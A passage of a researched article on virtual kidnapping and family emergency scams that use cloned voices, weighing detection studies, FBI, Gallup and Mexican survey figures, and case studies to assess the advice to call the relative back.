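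*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to simulating a family scam call. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends and staged phone calls in which one member of each pair heard the other's cloned voice from a number they trusted. They found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive, and the participants thought it would work best in a family emergency. The paper reports themes from the participants' accounts, and 14 people are too few for a useful error rate. Some of the persuasive effect also came from the trusted number.

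So none of these experiments shows how often parents would accept a clone of their own child's voice, crying, over the phone. Some conditions of a real call probably favour the scammer. Phone lines remove detail from a voice, and when Barrington, Barua and colleagues added noise and compression to their recordings, the error rate of their best detection software rose by about seven percentage points. Fear and hurry are also unlikely to help a parent notice a fake. Other conditions may favour the parent, who knows the child's voice far better than a fan knows a celebrity's and can talk back to the caller. The 83% acceptance rate is therefore a rough guide to real calls, and could be too high or too low.

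### What is left of "listen carefully to the voice"

The FBI was slower than the FTC to stop relying on the voice to identify a caller. In a December 2024 notice, it recommended a secret family word but also told people to "listen closely to the tone and word choice" to tell a real call from a cloned one. Its December 2025 notice on virtual kidnapping left out the advice about listening.

The experiments cast doubt on the first half of the tip. A clone copies tone, and in Barrington's second experiment, listeners who were concentrating on it, with no one threatening them, missed about four clones in ten. Some popular cues were also poor ones. Participants often mentioned background noise, which made no significant difference to their results, and the worst performers favoured breathing. The best performers mentioned the pace of speech more often.

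Most of these experiments didn't test word choice. Barrington's and López-Jareño's clones repeated the real speakers' words exactly, and Lavan's real and cloned voices all read the same passage. A scammer has to make up the words, and may get a nickname wrong or use a phrase the daughter never would. Listening for such mistakes is reasonable advice for a conversation, but it doesn't help much with a clip as short as the one Del Mastro heard, since almost anyone in trouble might say "I'm so scared".

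When the supposed hostage speaks normally, a voice that sounds like somebody else is still good evidence of fraud. In Barrington's first experiment, 59% of listeners never mistook two real clips of the same speaker for different people, while the median listener judged about one clone in six to be a different person from the real speaker. If the voice sounds right, the parent learns almost nothing, and if it is only screaming, the parent learns little whether or not it sounds right.

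The advice to ask to speak to the relative holds up better, provided the parent asks a question, because neither a stock scream nor a recorded clone can answer. The caller can refuse or cut the "hostage" off, but the parent will know that the question went unanswered. A live clone can answer in the relative's voice, so the check then depends on whether the impostor knows enough about the family to answer correctly.

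Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended questions to keep the speaker talking, because their listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. Participants also only listened to recordings, so we don't know whether a frightened parent would gain as much from a real conversation.

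### Altered photographs as proof of life

Virtual kidnappers also send fake pictures, which a family may ask for if it no longer trusts a voice. According to the FBI's December 2025 notice, they typically text the family, claim to have the relative, and send what looks like a genuine photo or video. Compared with confirmed photos of the relative, the fake often has mistakes, such as a missing tattoo or scar, or the wrong body proportions.

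Unlike a voice on the phone, a picture is something the family can keep and compare with others. Timed messages prevent this by making the picture disappear. The FBI recommends taking a screenshot or recording the image whenever possible. It also warns people who post about a missing relative that scammers may contact them with false information. These families already can't find the person, so scammers need much less evidence to make a false story believable.

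The two FBI notices list different kinds of flaw. The 2024 notice describes general signs of AI imagery, such as distorted hands, unrealistic teeth and inaccurate shadows, which better software can remove. The missing tattoo in the other notice depends on what the original photo showed and whether the person altering it knew about the tattoo, so a parent may notice it even in a technically perfect picture. But a scammer who starts from a good recent photo will get the tattoo right, so a correct tattoo proves nothing about where the person is now. Neither notice reports how often families spot a fake.

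Video doesn't prove a caller's identity either. Arshad retells the case of a finance worker in Hong Kong who paid out HK$200 million in 2024 after a video call with fake versions of his company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. He first suspected phishing, but put his doubts aside because the people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised.

### Asking the caller to do something a clone does badly

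Another approach is to give the caller a task that a person can do easily and voice-cloning software can't. Yasur and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, proposed such a test for live clones in January 2023 and named it after the CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. Voice-conversion software learns mainly from normal speech, so it tends to distort other sounds. The test checks whether the response sounds real, whether the caller did the task in the time allowed, and whether the voice stayed the same throughout. The last check stops an impostor from briefly switching off the clone and doing the task in his own voice.

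The researchers tested the idea on two of the best real-time cloning systems they could find. Detection software identified fakes with 71% accuracy when the caller had no task to perform, and with 91% to 100% accuracy, depending on the task, when the caller had one. In a separate test with 41 volunteers, most couldn't tell real audio from fake.

The improvement is large, but it was measured with software, on cloning systems from early 2023. Newer systems may handle the same tasks better. The paper suggests that the person on the phone might be able to hear the distortion, but the 91% to 100% figures don't measure that.

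The test is also poorly suited to a fake kidnapping. A bank or an employer can ask a caller to perform a task and end the call if he refuses. A parent would have to ask a sobbing daughter through a man who is threatening to kill her, and a real hostage might be unable to perform the task. The parent could easily attribute a distorted answer to terror, for the same reason that a stranger's scream was convincing.

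## How many people are targeted, how many pay, and how often a clone is involved

Experiments can show how convincing a voice clone is, but not how often scammers use one on families. Estimating that requires complaint records and surveys, which were mostly designed to track broader crimes. No single source has all four figures needed for a full answer: the number of calls, the number of people who paid, the money they lost and the share of calls that used a clone.

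### The FBI's $5 million

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), gives the most direct American figure. Victims reported losing more than $5 million in 2025 to distress scams, which the FBI describes as calls that mimic a loved one with a cloned voice. That was about 0.6% of the $893 million in losses from the 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds that year, with losses of $20.9 billion.

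The FBI doesn't give the number of distress complaints, but it puts them in the same category as romance fraud. In that category, 626 complaints mentioned AI, so at most 626 were AI distress scams. If all of them were, the $5 million in losses averages about $8,000 each. The average is higher if some were ordinary romance scams, as some surely were. Most callers in 2015 asked for $2,000 or less. Scammers may now ask for more, but people who lose more are also more likely to complain, which would raise the average.

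The FBI may count virtual kidnappings as extortion, since it has no category for them, gives each complaint only one crime type, and includes threats of physical harm in its definition of extortion. It received 1,764 extortion complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $2.9 million. Many of these were probably sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images, since IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion. Even if all $2.9 million came from fake kidnappings with cloned voices, the total including distress scams would be only about $8 million.

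These figures can't show whether the problem is growing. The FBI's three-year comparison for people aged 60 and over has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024 because IC3 didn't record the AI label in those years. The 2026 figures will allow the first comparison.

### How much goes unreported

The FBI counts only the scams that people report to it. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,173 American adults about scams in 2025. It estimated that 15.1 million people lost about $68 billion, more than four times the $16 billion reported to the FTC. Victims reported only 13% of the scams to the FTC or federal police. They reported 55% to a bank, but those reports usually don't reach the national systems that police use.

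The federal government received victims' reports of 3% of scams that cost less than $125 and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Among victims who told nobody, 75% said this was because they believed reporting wouldn't get the money back, and 58% because they didn't know where to report. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes a separate survey in which 28% of victims had told local or state police and 15% federal police.

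These rates can be used to roughly correct the FBI's $5 million. If families reported one dollar in five, the real loss to distress scams would be about $25 million. At 7%, the share of all scams in Gallup's survey that victims reported to federal police, it would be about $70 million. Even the larger figure is about 0.1% of Gallup's $68 billion. For such calls to make up even 1% of the money Americans lose to scams, the authorities would have to learn of them far less often than they learn of other scams.

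The correction assumes that people report distress calls about as often as other scams, which may be wrong. Someone who thinks a relative has been kidnapped is more likely to call the police than someone whose online purchase never arrived. But a local police report doesn't necessarily become an IC3 complaint, and an embarrassed grandparent may tell nobody.

### A longer record from Mexico

American complaint figures leave out nearly all the calls that failed. Mexico's statistics agency, INEGI, comes closer to counting them because each year it visits about 100,000 homes and asks adults which crimes they suffered, whether or not they told the police. Its *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública (ENVIPE) 2023* (2023) estimated 4.7 million extortions in 2022, 90.1% of them by phone. People handed over what the extortionist wanted in 8.7% of all cases, or about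 409,000 times.

The payment rate covers all extortion, including crimes quite unlike a fake kidnapping. The survey questionnaire, reproduced in the IHSN survey catalogue, separates phone extortion from demands at work, online, in the street and at a family business, and from *cobro de piso*, the protection money that gangs collect. A shopkeeper who faces a gang in person has more reason to pay than someone who can hang up. The payment rate for phone calls would be 9.7% if nobody who faced an in-person or online demand paid, and about 4% if half of them did.

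Earlier years show how much the mix matters:

| Year | Extortions by phone | Extortions that ended in payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 92.0% | 7.5% |
| 2016 | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| 2019 | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| 2022 | 90.1% | 8.7% |

The payment rate nearly doubled between 2016 and 2022, while the share of extortions that didn't happen by phone rose from 4.4% to 9.9%. If people paid about four in five non-phone demands in both years, that shift alone would explain the whole rise, and the payment rate for phone calls would have stayed at about 1%. INEGI doesn't publish separate payment rates for phone and non-phone extortion, so phone callers may also have become more persuasive. Either way, most of the rise came by 2019, before cloning tools were cheap and widely available.

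The extortion rate doesn't follow the spread of cloning either. INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública 2025 (ENVIPE)* (2025) gives rates of 7,719 extortions per 100,000 adults in 2017, 5,213 in 2023 and 5,971 in 2024. Some of the rise in 2024 could involve cloned voices, but the rate was still well below that of 2017.

These figures also don't show how many callers claimed to hold a relative. *Phone extortion* is a broad term. For example, *Evolución de la extorsión en México* (2015) separates fake prize calls from calls that threaten the target or the target's family. An expert quoted by Tec de Monterrey, a Mexican university, said that among the most common stories is that the target's family is in danger. He said that while one caller keeps the target on the phone, others may call a second relative and ask them for the money. The ONC, a Mexican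 crime observatory, has called for classifying extortion by more than how the criminal first made contact.

A few local figures list callers who pose as relatives separately. Between 1 and 25 December 2025, the Secretaría de Seguridad del Estado de México, the security ministry of the state that surrounds much of Mexico City, handled 2,523 complaints, of which 1,076 concerned phone extortion. In 235 cases, or about one complaint in eleven, the caller posed as a relative or acquaintance. These figures cover only people who contacted the authorities.

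The Mexican survey also helps estimate the starting odds that a ransom call to a parent is fake. INEGI estimated 79,852 kidnappings of household members in 2022, with a margin of error of about 20%, or roughly one kidnapping for every 53 phone extortions. If one phone extortion in ten involved a supposed hostage, there would be about five fake kidnappings for every real one, fewer than the ten or more that the Los Angeles police figures suggest. But almost half of the real kidnappings lasted less than a day, and some may never have involved a call to the family. Excluding those without a call would raise the odds that a ransom call is fake.

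Very little of this appears in official Mexican records. Riviera Maya News' *Extortion in Mexico Hits Highest Level in 11 Years, Coparmex Says* reports that the authorities recorded 6,562 extortion victims in the first half of 2026, the highest first-half figure in over a decade. The article draws on Coparmex, an employers' confederation, which cites INEGI for its estimate that 97% of extortions never enter the records. *ENVIPE* (Piz, 2026) puts the equivalent figure for all Mexican crime in 2025 at 93.4%. In the 2025 survey, the most common reason people gave for not reporting a crime was that it would be a waste of time. Because so many crimes go unrecorded, a rise in recorded victims may mean more crime or only more reporting.

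### What share of targets pay

The estimates of how many people pay range from about 1% to 12%, largely because each one starts from a different group.

In Mexico City, the Consejo Ciudadano, a citizens' council that runs a helpline, found around 2020 that 88% of the extortions people reported to it were only attempts, so at most 12% ended in payment. People who have lost money have more reason to call, which raises the share who paid, but some callers got advice in time to avoid paying, which lowers it.

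Erik Arbuthnot's estimate from the Hotel Tango case was far lower, about one success per hundred calls. He counted the calls prisoners made, including those to people with no children. Someone who hung up on an odd call after ten seconds may not remember it as extortion when an interviewer asks months later.

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group, surveyed 3,110 American adults about scams of every kind. Its report, *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), found that 82% had encountered a scam in the past year and 9% had lost money or data, so about 11% of those who encountered a scam lost money or data. Each person may have received hundreds of attempts in that year, so the rate per attempt must be much lower.

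| Source | Starting group | Share who paid or lost something |
|---|---|---|
| Arbuthnot, on the 2015 calls | Calls from prisoners to American numbers | About 1% |
| INEGI, 2022 | Extortions that Mexican adults remembered, 90% by phone | 8.7% |
| Consejo Ciudadano, about 2020 | Extortions reported to a Mexico City helpline | Up to 12% |
| GASA, 2026 | American adults who met any scam in a year | About 11% |

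The risk of paying is higher than any of these rates for a parent who has heard the scream and believed it, but none of these sources measures that risk. They also don't give a separate rate for calls with a cloned voice. The FBI's figures can't be used to calculate one because they include losses but not the number of people who received a call and refused to pay.

### How anyone would know that a voice was cloned

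The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" when the information in it contains a reference to AI. Its analysts review complaints as appropriate, but the definition doesn't require a recording, a technical test or a confession. The FBI writes of romance and confidence scams with a "likely" AI connection, but SecureWorld's account of the same figures calls the connection "confirmed".

Most complaints of voice cloning must rest on what the target heard and concluded. The call is usually over before anyone thinks of recording it, and a recording wouldn't always show whether the voice was cloned, because a second of sobbing over a phone line gives an analyst little to work with. Cloning was easier to establish in the case of the fake Biden message in New Hampshire, because the message went to thousands of phones and the man who produced the audio could say which tool he had used. In a family scam,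 the police seldom reach the caller, so they usually can't ask how the voice was made.

A target's certainty that they heard their child doesn't show that a clone was used, since the parents who testified in 2018 were just as sure about a stock recording. In 2015 Valerie Sobel blamed an altered voicemail. A parent who has the same experience today will probably blame AI, because that explanation is now more familiar.

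Japan's "it's me" scam, or *ore ore sagi*, also depends on the target's own guess. The caller says little more than "it's me" and lets an older person decide which son or grandson is speaking. He then says he has lost a work bag or had an accident and needs money at once, and he blames a cold or a bad line for his strange voice. The scam was widespread in the 2000s, long before callers could clone voices. If voice cloning had existed then, some targets would have attributed the calls to it.

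The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a parent's recognition of the voice points to cloning. In the invented figures from earlier, a parent accepts a clone 90 times in 100 and a stranger's sobbing 18 times in 100. If 5% of fake kidnapping calls used a clone, about 21% of the parents who recognised the voice would have heard one. That share would be 56% if 20% of calls used a clone, and 83% if half did. So "it was my daughter's voice" makes a clone more likely, but how likely still depends mainly on how common clones are, which nobody has measured.

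Other details of a call are better evidence of whether a clone was used. A clone is more likely if the supposed hostage spoke several clear sentences in the relative's voice, and more likely still if she answered questions. It is also more likely if the caller used the relative's name before the parent did, because a caller who has prepared a clone must know whom he is imitating. A clone is less likely if the relative has never posted a video and has no voicemail greeting, though a scammer can get a sample by phoning the relative first. Police could easily record these details for every case, but the FBI's published categories include none of them.

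### Reading the 12% figure in both directions

In Gallup's survey, respondents said that 12% of the scams they described involved AI or a deepfake. This is the closest thing to a national estimate of how often scammers use AI, but it doesn't show how often they clone voices, because the question covered any use of AI. The scams ranged from fake shopping websites to investment offers, and only 15% began with a phone call. The scammers most often posed as technical support staff, bank employees, officials or financial advisers.

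The sample behind the figure is also small. Gallup (2026) ran the survey by web and mail in January and February, and about 10% of respondents reported a scam in their household. The 12% therefore comes from about 60 people, and sampling error alone could move it by three percentage points or more in either direction.

Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect, and Arshad likewise writes that the 12% may be an undercount. That is true of a chatbot that writes fluent messages, or of a clone so good that the target still believes the relative made the call. But people can also blame AI when the scammer used none, and both errors go into the same number:

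share who say AI was used = s × m + (1 − s) × f

Here *s* is the true share of scams that used AI, *m* is the share of victims of those scams who say so, and *f* is the share of other victims who wrongly say so. Very different values of *s* fit the same answer of 12%:

| Victims of AI scams who say so (*m*) | Other victims who wrongly say so (*f*) | True share of scams with AI (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
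| 90% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 16% |
| 30% | 2% | 36% |

The values of *m* and *f* are invented, because nobody has measured them for real scams. For scams in general, the undercount is probably the larger error, since a victim has no reason to notice that software wrote an email. In fake kidnappings, though, the voice is the most memorable part of the call, people have learned from the news to suspect cloning, and a recording of a stranger is just as convincing. For these calls *f* could be high, and if clones are still rare, even a modest *f* would make most reports of cloning wrong.

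The reported share of scams involving AI also depends on how people are asked. Only 2.2% of IC3 complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, compared with Gallup's 12%. The two figures cover different groups of scams, but Gallup also asked everyone about AI, while people who complain to the FBI may not bring it up. Asking directly picks up cases where victims would otherwise have left AI out, but it probably also prompts some guesses.

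Losses in investment complaints that mentioned AI came to $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. The FBI concludes from this gap that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would look the same if most investment scams had used no AI. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to check a sample of complaints that don't mention AI for signs of it, and check those that do to see how often the victim was right.

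## Calling the relative back: how the check works and what cases show

If the supposed hostage answers her own phone at work, the kidnapping is fake, and the family doesn't have to work out whether a person or software produced the crying on the other call. After a Senate hearing on AI fraud in July 2026, ConsumerAffairs similarly advised people to verify the claim rather than try to judge the voice.

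### Why an outgoing call is hard to fake

The calling side supplies the number that appears on a ringing phone. A company can show its main number on every employee's calls, and a scammer can show a number that isn't his. The receiving phone looks for that number in its own contact list, so if the scammer has entered the daughter's number, the mother's phone shows the daughter's name. The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation has warned that virtual kidnappers can do this with saved contacts, according to ThreatRoundup's *Your Relative's Voice, Their Number, and a Fake Kidnapping* (2026).

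When the mother dials her daughter's number, her phone company finds the network that serves it, and that network rings the phone registered to the daughter's account. That is the daughter's own phone unless a criminal has diverted or taken over her number. The scammer's faked caller ID doesn't affect this routing, and a perfect voice clone doesn't help him because he isn't on the new call.

To check on a relative, the person who got the call has to dial a number they already know, not the last one in their call log. Redialling an unfamiliar number reaches the scammer or a stranger whose number the scammer has spoofed. When Deborah Del Mastro was called in May 2026, her phone showed a local number with no name.

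An answer from the relative is very strong evidence that the kidnapping is fake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a relative who is free picks up 60 times in 100, while a real hostage manages to answer and say convincingly that she is at work once in 500. A normal answer is then 300 times as likely if the kidnapping is fake as if it is real. A mother who was 90% sure that the kidnapping was real should now put the chance at about 3%. If the scammer could have cloned the relative's voice, recognising it on the ransom call barely changes the odds.

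An unanswered call is much weaker evidence than an answered one. On the same figures, a free relative fails to pick up 40 times in 100 and a hostage almost always fails to, so an unanswered call is about 2.5 times as likely if the kidnapping is real. That moves the odds from one real kidnapping for every ten fakes to one for every four. The kidnapping is still probably fake, but a frightened parent can mistake the unanswered call for confirmation.

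### Making the check

In its 2023 advice on cloned voices, Los Angeles County DCBA's *Scammers Use AI to Enhance Family Emergency Scams* (2023), the county's consumer-affairs department told residents to call the person on a number they know is theirs. If that fails, they should try another family member or the person's friends. ThreatRoundup adds someone who is with the relative at the time. Put together with the older FBI tips, the procedure is:

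1. Hang up. If that feels too dangerous, leave the caller talking and use a second phone, a text message or a person nearby.
2. Call or text the relative on a known number, or look up the relative's location if the family shares it.
3. If there is no answer, contact whoever should be with the relative now, such as a teacher, a colleague or a friend's parent.
4. Have the relative speak to the person who took the call.

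The last step isn't in either list, but two of the cases below suggest that it matters.

Ways of checking on a relative differ in speed and in what they prove. The caller can't hear a text being sent, but anyone holding the relative's phone could reply. Checking a shared location is quicker, but it only shows where the phone is. Del Mastro's family now shares locations, according to *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026). A conversation takes the longest but proves the most, because the relative can answer questions.

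Advisers disagree about the first step. ThreatRoundup tells people not to stay on the line while they check. The experts in WSLS's *AI voice cloning scams on the rise* (2026) suggest texting or calling from another phone, which a target can do without hanging up. A second phone helps only if it has the right numbers saved, and many people know few numbers by heart. Couples can prepare by saving the numbers of each other's relatives, schools and workplaces.

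### Five and a half hours without a call to the daughter

In *The Worst Day of My Life*, Del Mastro (2026) told the Senate Special Committee on Aging's July hearing, *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), about the call she received. The phone rang at 10:22, while she was at breakfast with her husband. A man asked whether her daughter had panic attacks, then played a voice that was crying and apologising. He wanted $20,000.

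Del Mastro dressed and left the house with the man still on the line. On her way out she mouthed to her husband that someone had kidnapped her daughter, but he could only tell that something was seriously wrong. A note reading "call Sarah" might have ended the scam before any money was paid.

She sent $2,000 from a Walmart and texted the caller a photo of the receipt. She could therefore send texts during the call, and one to Sarah would have taken the same few seconds. Then she found she had locked her keys in her car and had to phone her husband to collect her. She doesn't explain in her statement how she did this with the man on the line, but it means she could also make calls.

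Del Mastro and her husband were now both in the car, and neither phoned Sarah. Del Mastro sent another $500 from a Walgreens and texted the caller that receipt too. Her husband, now as frightened as she was, sent $1,700. About four hours into the call, the caller put the voice on again, and it told Del Mastro sadly that it was sorry and loved her. In her fundraising appeal, *Support for Deborah and Paul After a Terrifying Scam*, she recalled that he had dictated what she could say to her "daughter". If he was playing a recording, this would have let him make it sound like a reply. The couple then sent their last $1,200.

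Del Mastro finally called her daughter, Sarah, because the caller told her to. He said he had released Sarah at the entrance to a Walmart, and Del Mastro called when she couldn't find her there. Sarah answered quietly that she was at work. The call-back check exposed the fraud immediately, but by then the couple had no more money to lose, which Del Mastro suspects is why the man ended the scam.

Fear explains part of the delay. The man had warned Del Mastro that she wouldn't see her daughter again if they lost touch, and he listened for every sound. But she also told Quigley, "I didn't question it at all." Advice to check when something seems suspicious can't help someone who suspects nothing. In her appeal she wrote that she might have sensed something wrong if she hadn't heard the voice twice.

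A rule based on what the caller wants doesn't have this weakness. Erin West of Operation Shamrock, an anti-scam organisation, told Quigley to treat any message that raises anxiety and requires moving money immediately as a scam. A family could agree to always phone the relative first after such a message, even if everyone believes the story.

The same delay occurs in family emergency scams. Malwarebytes' *'Car crash victim' calls mother for help and $15K bail money* describes how a woman named Sharon lost $15,000 of retirement savings to callers who she believes had cloned her daughter's voice. Her daughter was also at work and answered the phone, but the money was already gone.

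### Five minutes to find the daughter

Jennifer DeStefano, of Scottsdale, Arizona, received her call in January 2023, according to AZPM's *Kelly warns Congress on the dangers of AI scams* (2023), though The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot* puts it in April. She described it in June 2023 at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

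DeStefano was on her way to pick up her younger daughter from a dance rehearsal when she got a call from an unknown number. Her 15-year-old, Brianna, was away with her father for a ski race, and DeStefano answered in case it was a hospital. She heard Brianna's voice sobbing "Mom" and at first casually asked what had happened, according to her testimony in CBN's *Parents Worst Nightmare*. Then a man demanded $1 million.

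DeStefano put her phone on mute, opened the door and screamed for help, she told Good Morning America. Somebody she knew overheard and called 911. The dispatcher recognised the call as a common scam and asked whether DeStefano had spoken to her daughter, Brianna, directly. Accounts differ on whether DeStefano or another mother reached DeStefano's husband, but he confirmed that Brianna was safe. It took five minutes to track Brianna down, according to On Your Side's *Scottsdale mom testifies about 'terrorizing' AI scam*.

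The man had meanwhile lowered his demand to $50,000 and told DeStefano to bring it in cash, in a van, with a bag over her head. She paid nothing. A five-minute check would probably have been fast enough in Del Mastro's case too, since she had to get dressed and drive to a shop before she could send the first $2,000.

DeStefano had help that Del Mastro lacked. She was near other parents and muted the call, so people the caller didn't control could make calls. Her caller also wanted cash in person, which left more time. A target alone in a car who has to wire $500 has less help and less time.

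DeStefano was told that Brianna was safe but believed it only once she had spoken to her daughter, according to The Independent's *Mother testifies about fearing her daughter was kidnapped after AI voice scam*. Someone else's assurance was weak evidence compared with the sobbing she had just heard and taken to be Brianna's. Once they were speaking, she repeatedly asked Brianna whether she was really with her father.

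The check worked without anyone having to identify the voice. Courthouse News describes it as an AI clone, while Good Morning America left open who or what had been on the line. The Daily Wire notes that Brianna had no public social media accounts, though she had given interviews for school and sports. These facts are consistent with either a clone or a stranger's own voice.

### A father who knew and a mother who didn't believe him

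An older case from the Dallas area shows the same disbelief without any sign of cloning. AARP's *The Virtual Kidnapping of a Gymnast* is a podcast interview with Sheratan Johnson and her ex-husband, Brian. A caller who knew her name said he had her daughter in a van. Her three daughters were all out, and the youngest girl's gymnastics club had recently reported a strange van in its car park. When Johnson doubted the caller, an accomplice screamed "Mom", according to a reporter who heard her recording. Johnson thought the voice might be one of her daughters' but wasn't sure.

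While the man talked, Johnson used another phone to call Brian, as the advice recommends. He was in a meeting and let the first call go, then answered the second and heard a man's voice in the background. Brian phoned his mother, who had taken the 10-year-old to gymnastics that morning, and she confirmed that the girl had got there. But someone could have taken the girl afterwards, so he drove to the gym, where the coach told him that his daughter was inside.

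He still didn't know what was happening and wondered whether the caller meant another of the girls. He phoned the eldest, who was fine, and then the mother of his middle daughter's volleyball teammate in Denver, who could see both girls playing. He had accounted for all three children with two calls and a visit to the gym.

Sheratan Johnson was still obeying the caller. She had withdrawn money and sent it to Mexico, and was asking her mother-in-law for more. Brian was texting her, but she wasn't sure the messages came from him. He finally asked her to meet him at the first house they had bought together, a place the caller wouldn't know. She found the house boarded up and feared the kidnappers were holding him inside.

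When Brian arrived, he shouted at her to hang up. She refused and told him the men had their daughter. The call then dropped by accident. She was certain the men would kill the girl, and when the phone rang again she apologised. She eventually hung up, but when Brian told her the girl was in class, she insisted she had heard her on the phone. She wasn't convinced until he brought the girl home about half an hour later. She had lost about $150.

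The coach at the gym had offered to fetch the girl, but Brian told the coach to leave her where she was. That was sensible if kidnappers were on their way, as he feared, but a call from the girl to her mother might have persuaded Sheratan sooner than his texts did. Someone who finds the relative should get the relative and the target talking, preferably by having the target call a number she already knows.

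### When each check happened

These cases and several from 2015 to 2017 differ in who reached the relative and whether money had already moved:

| Target | Who checked, and how | When | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathie Gross | Hung up and called the school | Before any payment | None |
| O.C. Smith | Police officers he flagged down confirmed the children were at school | Before any payment | None |
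| Jennifer DeStefano | Bystanders and her husband | Within about five minutes | None |
| Sheratan Johnson | Her ex-husband, in person and by phone | After one payment | About $150 |
| "Richard Mendelstein" | His wife, by phone and video | Before he knew of it, he had paid | A wire to Mexico |
| Wendy Mueller | Exchanged texts with her daughter | After about six hours | Several transfers |
| Deborah Del Mastro | Called her daughter when the caller told her to | After about five and a half hours | $5,400 |
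| "Sharon" | A call that her daughter answered at work | After payment | $15,000 |

Everyone in the table who learned the truth before paying kept their money, but that is almost true by definition. The table can't show how often a check succeeds, because it includes only cases that reached a reporter, a court or a senator. A father who called his son's school thirty seconds into the scam and learned that his son was safe would have had little to report.

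Arbuthnot told Jakobs that most people soon learned the truth or hung up. His remark comes closest to describing the missing group, but he gave no figure for either outcome. Some people may have learned the truth by making a call, and others because the child was in the next room. Police in Lancaster, Texas, where Johnson lives, also told the reporter who covered her case that most people don't fall for such calls. The reporter doubted it, but neither he nor the police had a count.

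The people who check also differ from those who don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 parents hear a scream, of whom 500 doubt the story and 500 believe it. Among the doubters, 80% check, and 10% of the rest pay. Among the believers only 10% check, and 60% of the rest pay. If every check succeeds, the result is:

| | Parents | Check at once | Don't check | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt the story | 500 | 400 | 100 | 10 |
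| Believe the story | 500 | 50 | 450 | 270 |

About half of the parents who didn't check would pay, compared with none of those who did. But most of the parents who checked were doubters, few of whom would have paid even without checking. Persuading every doubter to check would reduce the number of payers only from 280 to 270, while raising checking among believers from 10% to 20% would reduce it to 250. The value of the advice therefore depends on whether people follow it when they are already convinced, as Del Mastro was.

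A trial could measure whether teaching people to call back makes them more likely to do it. Researchers have already staged voice-cloned calls between consenting relatives, though with only seven pairs. A larger version could teach half the participants to call back, wait some weeks, and count how many in each group did so before agreeing to pay. Participants would not feel the terror of a real threat, so the trial would probably overstate how many parents would call back in a real scam.

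### The objection to hanging up

Anyone who tells a parent to hang up is asking them to risk their child's life. If one call in eleven is real, as the Los Angeles police figures suggest, a parent might reasonably pay $2,000 to remove a 9% risk. Lloyd Brumfield, the reporter who covered Johnson's case, understood why she had paid and asked AARP's interviewer, "wouldn't you err on the side of, of caution"?

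Paying the ransom is the cautious choice only if the parent can't check on the child first, or if checking is more dangerous than paying. Texting the child takes a few seconds. If the kidnapping is real and the kidnapper has the child's phone, he will see "Are you okay?", which any parent might send. Brumfield also pointed out that Johnson would have struggled to contact the police with only a cellphone. That is a fair point about making a second call, but Del Mastro's receipts show that one phone is enough for texting.

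Hanging up is riskier than texting, though probably less risky than it feels. A kidnapper who wants money has a reason to call again, and he knows that mobile calls drop. This is less reassuring if the kidnapper is an angry acquaintance or has another motive. The dropped call did no harm in Johnson's case, but her caller had no hostage.

Staying on the line also makes it harder to take in evidence that the relative is safe. Johnson had a second phone and a stream of messages from her ex-husband, who had found all their children, yet she said that texting and listening at the same time left everything "very jumbled in my mind". While the caller keeps talking, the target has to weigh each reassuring message against his threats to cut off her daughter's fingers. A parent who can bring herself to hang up will find it easier to believe her daughter when she picks up.

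People who can't hang up can mute the phone so that the caller doesn't hear them cry for help. DeStefano needed to do this for only a few minutes.

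## When the relative cannot be reached or the line cannot be trusted

A call to the relative's known number proves little if nobody answers, and some virtual kidnappers make sure the relative won't answer before they call the family. Criminals can also make an outgoing call reach the wrong person, though they have mostly done this to steal from bank customers.

### A relative who doesn't pick up

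Felix Rios, an army veteran from Houston, had just left a doctor's appointment in El Paso with his pregnant wife when he heard a voice he took for his mother's say in Spanish that she had been in an accident. A man then claimed he had thrown her in the back of his truck because she had seen him moving weapons and drugs. His mother was actually at work. Rios seems to have texted her, which was the right thing to do, but her replies reached him only near the end of the call, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Houston native loses over $1,000 in scam call*. By then he had sent $1,100, all the couple had. Nothing in his account suggests anyone had tampered with his mother's phone.

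Families can wait much longer for news if they have trouble reaching the relative even on an ordinary day. In The Star's *‘They’ said they had US woman’s son. ‘They’ demanded money* (2022), a mother describes a call from a strange number on which she heard someone sob "Mom, Momma, please come get me." Her son was 33, mentally ill and homeless in Los Angeles, and she always answered strange numbers in case it was him. A man in his position has no employer or teacher who can say where he is. She waited for days before she learned that the kidnapping was fake.

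Callers can also choose a time when the relative is unlikely to answer. KENS 5 reported that Simone Boustead was asleep at home near New Orleans when her parents got a call at two in the morning that showed her number. They were told she would be hurt unless they wired money. *Kidnapping Part 4*, by the security consultancy TorchStone Global, describes calls timed for when children were in a cinema. Nobody has counted how often relatives fail to pick up, but it must be common, since people sleep, drive and work with their phones in a bag. The relative can usually be reached within hours, but a parent who has been told to pay within minutes needs somebody who can go and check in person.

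### Silence the caller has arranged

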